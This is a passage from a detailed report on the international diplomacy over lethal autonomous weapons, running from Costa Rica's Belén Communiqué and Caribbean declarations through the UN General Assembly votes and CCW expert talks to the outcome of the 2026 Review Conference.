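The first text clearly derived from the communiqué came a month later, on 25 March 2023, when leaders at the Ibero-American Summit in Santo Domingo adopted the *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). They said they were echoing the Belén text and repeated much of its wording, including its reference to other multilateral forums. This brought in the support of Andorra, Portugal and Spain and raised the matter from delegates to heads of state and government. The leaders also added the responsibility of non-state armed groups and the human rights of victims to the passage on accountability, but they asked for "negotiation" without the word "urgent".

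The Caribbean declaration went further. CARICOM's security agency, IMPACS, held a conference in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September with the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and one of its members, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. Costa Rica's UN ambassador, Maritza Chan-Valverde, spoke at the opening, but Costa Rica was a guest and the declaration was the Caribbean states' own.

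That declaration supplied the definition that the Belén Communiqué lacked. As quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the states would ban unpredictable or uncontrollable systems that can use force without meaningful human control, ban systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulate the rest. The ICRC wanted the second ban, but Draft Protocol VI left it out.

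CARICOM also stressed domestic security. Its governments worried about weapons reaching criminals and gangs, and about the use of autonomous systems in policing and at borders. Costa Rica made a similar argument about criminal groups in its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General.

The declaration's boldest demand, a ban on targeting people, was less prominent a month later. Speaking for CARICOM's 14 UN members, Wallace (2023) announced in *First Committee General Debate* that they had joined the effort to prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" autonomous weapons, but he did not mention weapons aimed at people. He may have left them out only for brevity, since the speech covered everything from ammunition to nuclear weapons.

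Wallace acknowledged the work done in the CCW and asked for a broader discussion that would include more states. Meanwhile, some Caribbean governments were moving towards joining the CCW. Caribbean Times' *Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* reported on a July 2023 CARICOM workshop about getting more countries to join the convention. By November 2024, Trinidad and Tobago was the convention's newest party, as Duncan (2024) noted on behalf of New Zealand in *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention*.

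### Back in Geneva

Costa Rica had regional support when it attended the annual meeting of CCW parties from 15 to 17 November 2023. Russia objected to letting observers speak in formal sessions, and after a day of argument the parties held the whole meeting informally. Costa Rica and many other states defended the established practice of letting observers speak.

*CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that Costa Rica then spoke for those of the 36 endorsing states that were parties to the CCW. The group supported a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and described a CCW protocol as one way to achieve it. It wanted weapons to remain under meaningful human control and the rules to preserve "predictability, proportionality and explainability". The group's position was more specific than the Belén text but still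 did not list banned weapons.

The group had not agreed on a forum. Colombia, Cuba, Guatemala and Spain also spoke in favour of dealing with autonomous weapons in the CCW, as did India and the United States. Cuba, Guatemala and Spain supported a treaty as well, while the United States preferred voluntary measures. China said it would back a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once there was a common understanding of what they were and "conditions are ripe". At this meeting, the parties told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument. Varella and Acheson, who campaign for a treaty, thought nothing short of a negotiating mandate would be a meaningful advance.

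### Reception and influence

The warmest responses came from organisations that already wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots praised the region's "genuine political leadership". The Future of Life Institute (2023) saw an attempt at "gradually sidelining" the CCW talks in Geneva, although Costa Rica continued to work there. Article 36 was more measured. It noted that the communiqué set no specific roadmap, but argued that the text made political work outside the CCW seem normal.

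The ICRC also wants binding rules, though it is not a campaign group. It welcomed the region's leadership when the experts met in March, and at the same session Human Rights Watch (2023) joined earlier speakers in welcoming the communiqué. Nakamitsu's presence at the conference signalled approval from the UN Secretariat, which also favoured a treaty. The communiqué does not seem to have persuaded the sceptical states, as India, Russia and the United States kept their positions.

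Evidence that the Belén Communiqué influenced later regional meetings is limited. Luxembourg had already planned its April 2023 conference when the Belén states met. At a conference in Port of Spain that September, the ICRC's director for the Americas mentioned the communiqué alongside texts adopted that year by the Organization of American States and two Central American bodies, but did not say it had led to them. In his address to the same conference, published by Antigua News Room as *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*, the Caribbean diplomat Sir Ronald Sanders did credit Costa Rica with being "proactive".

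The Philippines, which later hosted a meeting for the Indo-Pacific, directly acknowledged the Costa Rican conference. *Opening Remarks of Hon. Enrique A. Manalo* lists San José among the discussions the Philippines had supported and says the Manila meeting should "complement developments in other regions". This shows that the Philippines was aware of the conference, but not that it was copying it. Human Rights Watch (2024) places both meetings, and another in Sierra Leone, in the series that preceded Austria's large Vienna conference of April 2024, but being part of the same series is weak evidence of influence.

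Costa Rica itself made the strongest use of the communiqué, citing it in a September 2023 speech to the General Assembly when it announced that it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico. The states at Belén had not promised a resolution, but their reference to other forums allowed for one.

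## From General Assembly votes to the 2026 Review Conference

On 21 October 2022, Austria read out a joint statement in the First Committee for 70 states, including Costa Rica. The statement, a forerunner of the resolution that Costa Rica announced in September 2023, called for internationally agreed rules and limits on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules should be binding. Governments do not vote on joint statements, so the sponsors learned how many would sign this one but not how many would oppose it.

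### Four votes in New York

Austria led the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Costa Rica co-sponsored all three. States vote on each resolution twice, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Text | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
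| Resolution 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Draft L.41, later resolution 80/57 (2025) | That CCW parties complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Draft of October 2026 | That CCW parties proceed to negotiations | 163–5–9 | No vote before the Review Conference |

The 2023 resolution produced report A/79/88, in which Costa Rica set out its position. The 2024 resolution led to talks in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, where the more than 60 UN members that had not joined the CCW could speak on the same footing as everyone else. The meeting had no power to make decisions. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing prepared for the meeting, reminded delegates that the Geneva experts were already at work under "a carefully crafted formula".

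The UN General Assembly draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had 21 sponsors when they tabled it on 14 October. Only six of the 33 states that had endorsed the Belén Communiqué were among them: Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela. More of the 33 may have signed on as sponsors before the vote, but endorsing the communiqué evidently did not commit a government to sponsoring later drafts.

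The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. It also voted against the 2026 draft, as did Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while China abstained, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The campaign announced the result under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

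### Why the votes opened no negotiations

None of the four texts would have started negotiations, even if every state had voted for it. The first two requested a report and a meeting. The other two made requests of the CCW parties, which Russia could still block in Geneva after losing the vote in New York.

The sponsors could have proposed a resolution to convene a negotiating conference, like the one the Assembly adopted on nuclear weapons in 2016. They would probably have lost many supporters, because a number of governments want a treaty negotiated in the CCW. South Africa took this position in September 2026, when a preparatory committee met in Geneva to plan the Review Conference. Its delegate asked for "a clear negotiating mandate" and in the same speech warned against moving the talks elsewhere, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the debate, *Seventh Review Conference of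 the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil called the CCW "the best path". The 163 votes of October 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how many states would vote for a conference convened by the Assembly.

Russia told the committee that its position had not changed and that existing law was enough. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war, would let each state choose its own forms of human control, and considers discussion in any other forum counterproductive. India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, wanted no "parallel mandates" and no stigma on new technology. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argues that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits and that well-used autonomy can lower the risk to civilians.

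Singapore said it shared the hope for binding rules but returned to the harder objection that a treaty without the main military powers would achieve little. South Korea also wanted all the major states in the process. Russia's position is harder to accommodate than Singapore's because it objects to any forum but the CCW and sees no need for new rules there.

### The rolling text gathers support

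Meanwhile, the experts in Geneva had worked from a rolling text, a set of draft elements that their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, compiled from states' proposals in 2024 and kept revising. They spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years.

In September 2025 Brazil delivered a *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) for 39 parties, including Costa Rica, and three observer states. The signatories called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, said they were ready to begin, and asked others to support that goal. They included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, so support was not limited to small states without arms industries. Argentina and the Philippines, which had both sponsored Draft Protocol VI with Costa Rica, did not sign.

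Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement as a working paper for the annual meeting of CCW parties that November. Costa Rica was again among the states named on it. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined, bringing the total to 46 states by Stop Killer Robots' count. The supporters had little chance to argue for it at the meeting, which lasted 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate, adopted a report and set the dates for 2026.

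Support passed 70 states in 2026. At the experts' last session, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties. A week later, Ireland told the preparatory committee that a majority of the CCW's parties had called for negotiations. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March, however, that In den Bosch expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument and saw a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the Review Conference failed to agree.

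### What the experts cut

The opening paragraph of the December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS records only provisional agreement, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This was the text's weakness, because a delegation could accept a paragraph for two years and still strike it out in the final week.

That is roughly what happened. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, and Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". It did not name them. Ireland, Brazil and Norway listed the losses:

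- the requirements that autonomous weapons be reliable and predictable, and that investigators be able to trace how people used them;
- legal reviews of weapons that someone has modified after approval;
- human authorisation before a system makes material changes to its mission or its targets;
- the reference to ethical perspectives.

Brazil added that the prohibitions were weaker and that the text no longer acknowledged the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

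These points were central for Costa Rica because the experts removed most of the language that could support its proposed ban on unpredictable and untraceable systems.

The final text still has some useful provisions. It defines an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can kill. The definition excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. The Harpy seems to meet the definition because its crew never choose the particular radar it attacks. Users of such a system would have to place suitable limits on the types of target, the duration and the area, operate it under a responsible chain of command, and be able to deactivate it where feasible. States would also have to guard against biased data and operators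 who trust the machine too much, and they could not transfer responsibility to it.

The words "where feasible" would help an army that wanted the loitering munition discussed earlier, which cannot be called back. The report also contains no ban on weapons aimed at people.

Governments interpreted the adopted text differently. France said it contained "clear prohibitions" and confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that it did not reflect that approach. The United States praised the new description of the weapons and the passages on human judgement, but wanted more time for the rest. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Before the cuts, the ICRC had called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, and it later said much the same of the weaker version combined with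 the body of work behind it. Its delegate told the committee that the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible step left was to write the instrument.

### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026 with three incompatible proposals for what the experts should do next.

| | Instrument | Deadline | Meeting days |
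| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Seven states, in paper WP.7 | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Legal nature left open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

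The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted to settle the open questions during negotiations and saw no point in another round of discussion beforehand. The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications.

Russia began with procedural objections, as it had in 2022 and 2023. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the transcript of the opening session, records that Russia had let observers take part in the September preparatory committee only because that meeting was "technical", and on condition that this set no precedent. In November it objected to observers again, especially the European Union. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and had to hold discussions informally, according to an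 AFP report published by Teletica, *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial* (2026).

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted nearly a hundred governments in favour of a treaty. In ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026), the Spanish news agency EFE gave the same figure and attributed it to observers of the talks. The campaign based its tally on speeches and statements, and some of the 98 may not be CCW parties, but the ICRC also described the majority for negotiations as overwhelming.

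The majority did not get its mandate. The last session was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran through the night. Delegates gathered around the Russian representative during a planned short break, and about fifteen later went to a staircase to talk quietly. "Some countries have the power and others the majority," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says the attempt ended just before five on Saturday morning and blames Russian objections. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some countries had refused the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead.

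The final document therefore asks the experts to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, they are to specify which rules of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how armed forces should implement them. They must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In their report they will recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The document records the failure to adopt an agenda but does not identify who objected.

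This was less of a defeat when compared with the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument and allowed three years to write them. The new mandate covers the instrument itself and allows two years. Thöni told the press that the states had agreed to begin. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "diluted" and said it does not pave the way to binding law, and Human Rights Watch was also disappointed. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. That is generous, because the experts must report to the parties in 2028 but can recommend a treaty in that report only if Russia and the United States let them. The United States got its ten days a year and kept a non-binding outcome possible, while the treaty's supporters got an explicit reference to a protocol and an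 earlier deadline than the United States had proposed.

### Costa Rica's part in 2026

Costa Rica's role in these events is hard to establish. No statement by its delegation at the Review Conference has been found, nor any record of whether it sponsored the October 2026 resolution or was among the 47 states in September or the 98 in November. It did not sponsor the seven-state paper, although its neighbour Panama and its usual partners Austria and Mexico did. It was also not among the 26 parties that spoke in the September debate on the future of the talks. Teletica, a Costa Rican broadcaster, carried the news agency account of the outcome without mentioning the country's position.

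A new government took office in San José in May 2026, so the silence could reflect a change of priorities, but the evidence for that is weak. Small missions often let a group speak for them, and the Philippines, which told the committee that it supported a negotiating mandate, did not sponsor the seven-state paper either. Costa Rica's last recorded position is in the joint paper of November 2025, in which it said it was ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. There is no sign that the new government has withdrawn or repeated that position.

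### The routes that remain

The experts will next meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. A treaty by this route would need consensus twice, first among the experts to recommend a binding protocol and then among the parties to adopt it. In September, Panama had doubted that the experts were worth their cost without a mandate to negotiate, and proposed limiting their meetings to five days if the old arrangement continued.

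The General Assembly could still convene a conference by majority vote, and a group of states could start its own process outside the UN. Either would mean proceeding without supporters who insist on the CCW.

Article 8 of the CCW offers a less familiar possibility, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) set out in an August paper. A state or group of states sends a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, currently at least 65 of the 128, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state, including those that have not joined the CCW. No single party can stop the conference from meeting. Panama was the only government to raise Article 8 in the September debate, citing an options paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore.

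If Ireland was right about the majority, there are in theory enough votes to convene a conference. But some of those governments signed a call for negotiations that they hoped everyone would join, and they might hesitate to force a conference on Russia and the United States. France, for example, said it could support a negotiating mandate, then offered to work on any mandate that might win consensus.

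Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents who attended could argue that the clause restores their veto. Supporters would have to persuade the conference to set its own voting rules, and a protocol adopted over that objection would face a dispute about its validity from the start.

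Any party can submit the proposal, so Costa Rica could do so without a core group or a budget. But if fewer than 65 governments agreed, it would have shown that the majority for a treaty was less committed than it had seemed.
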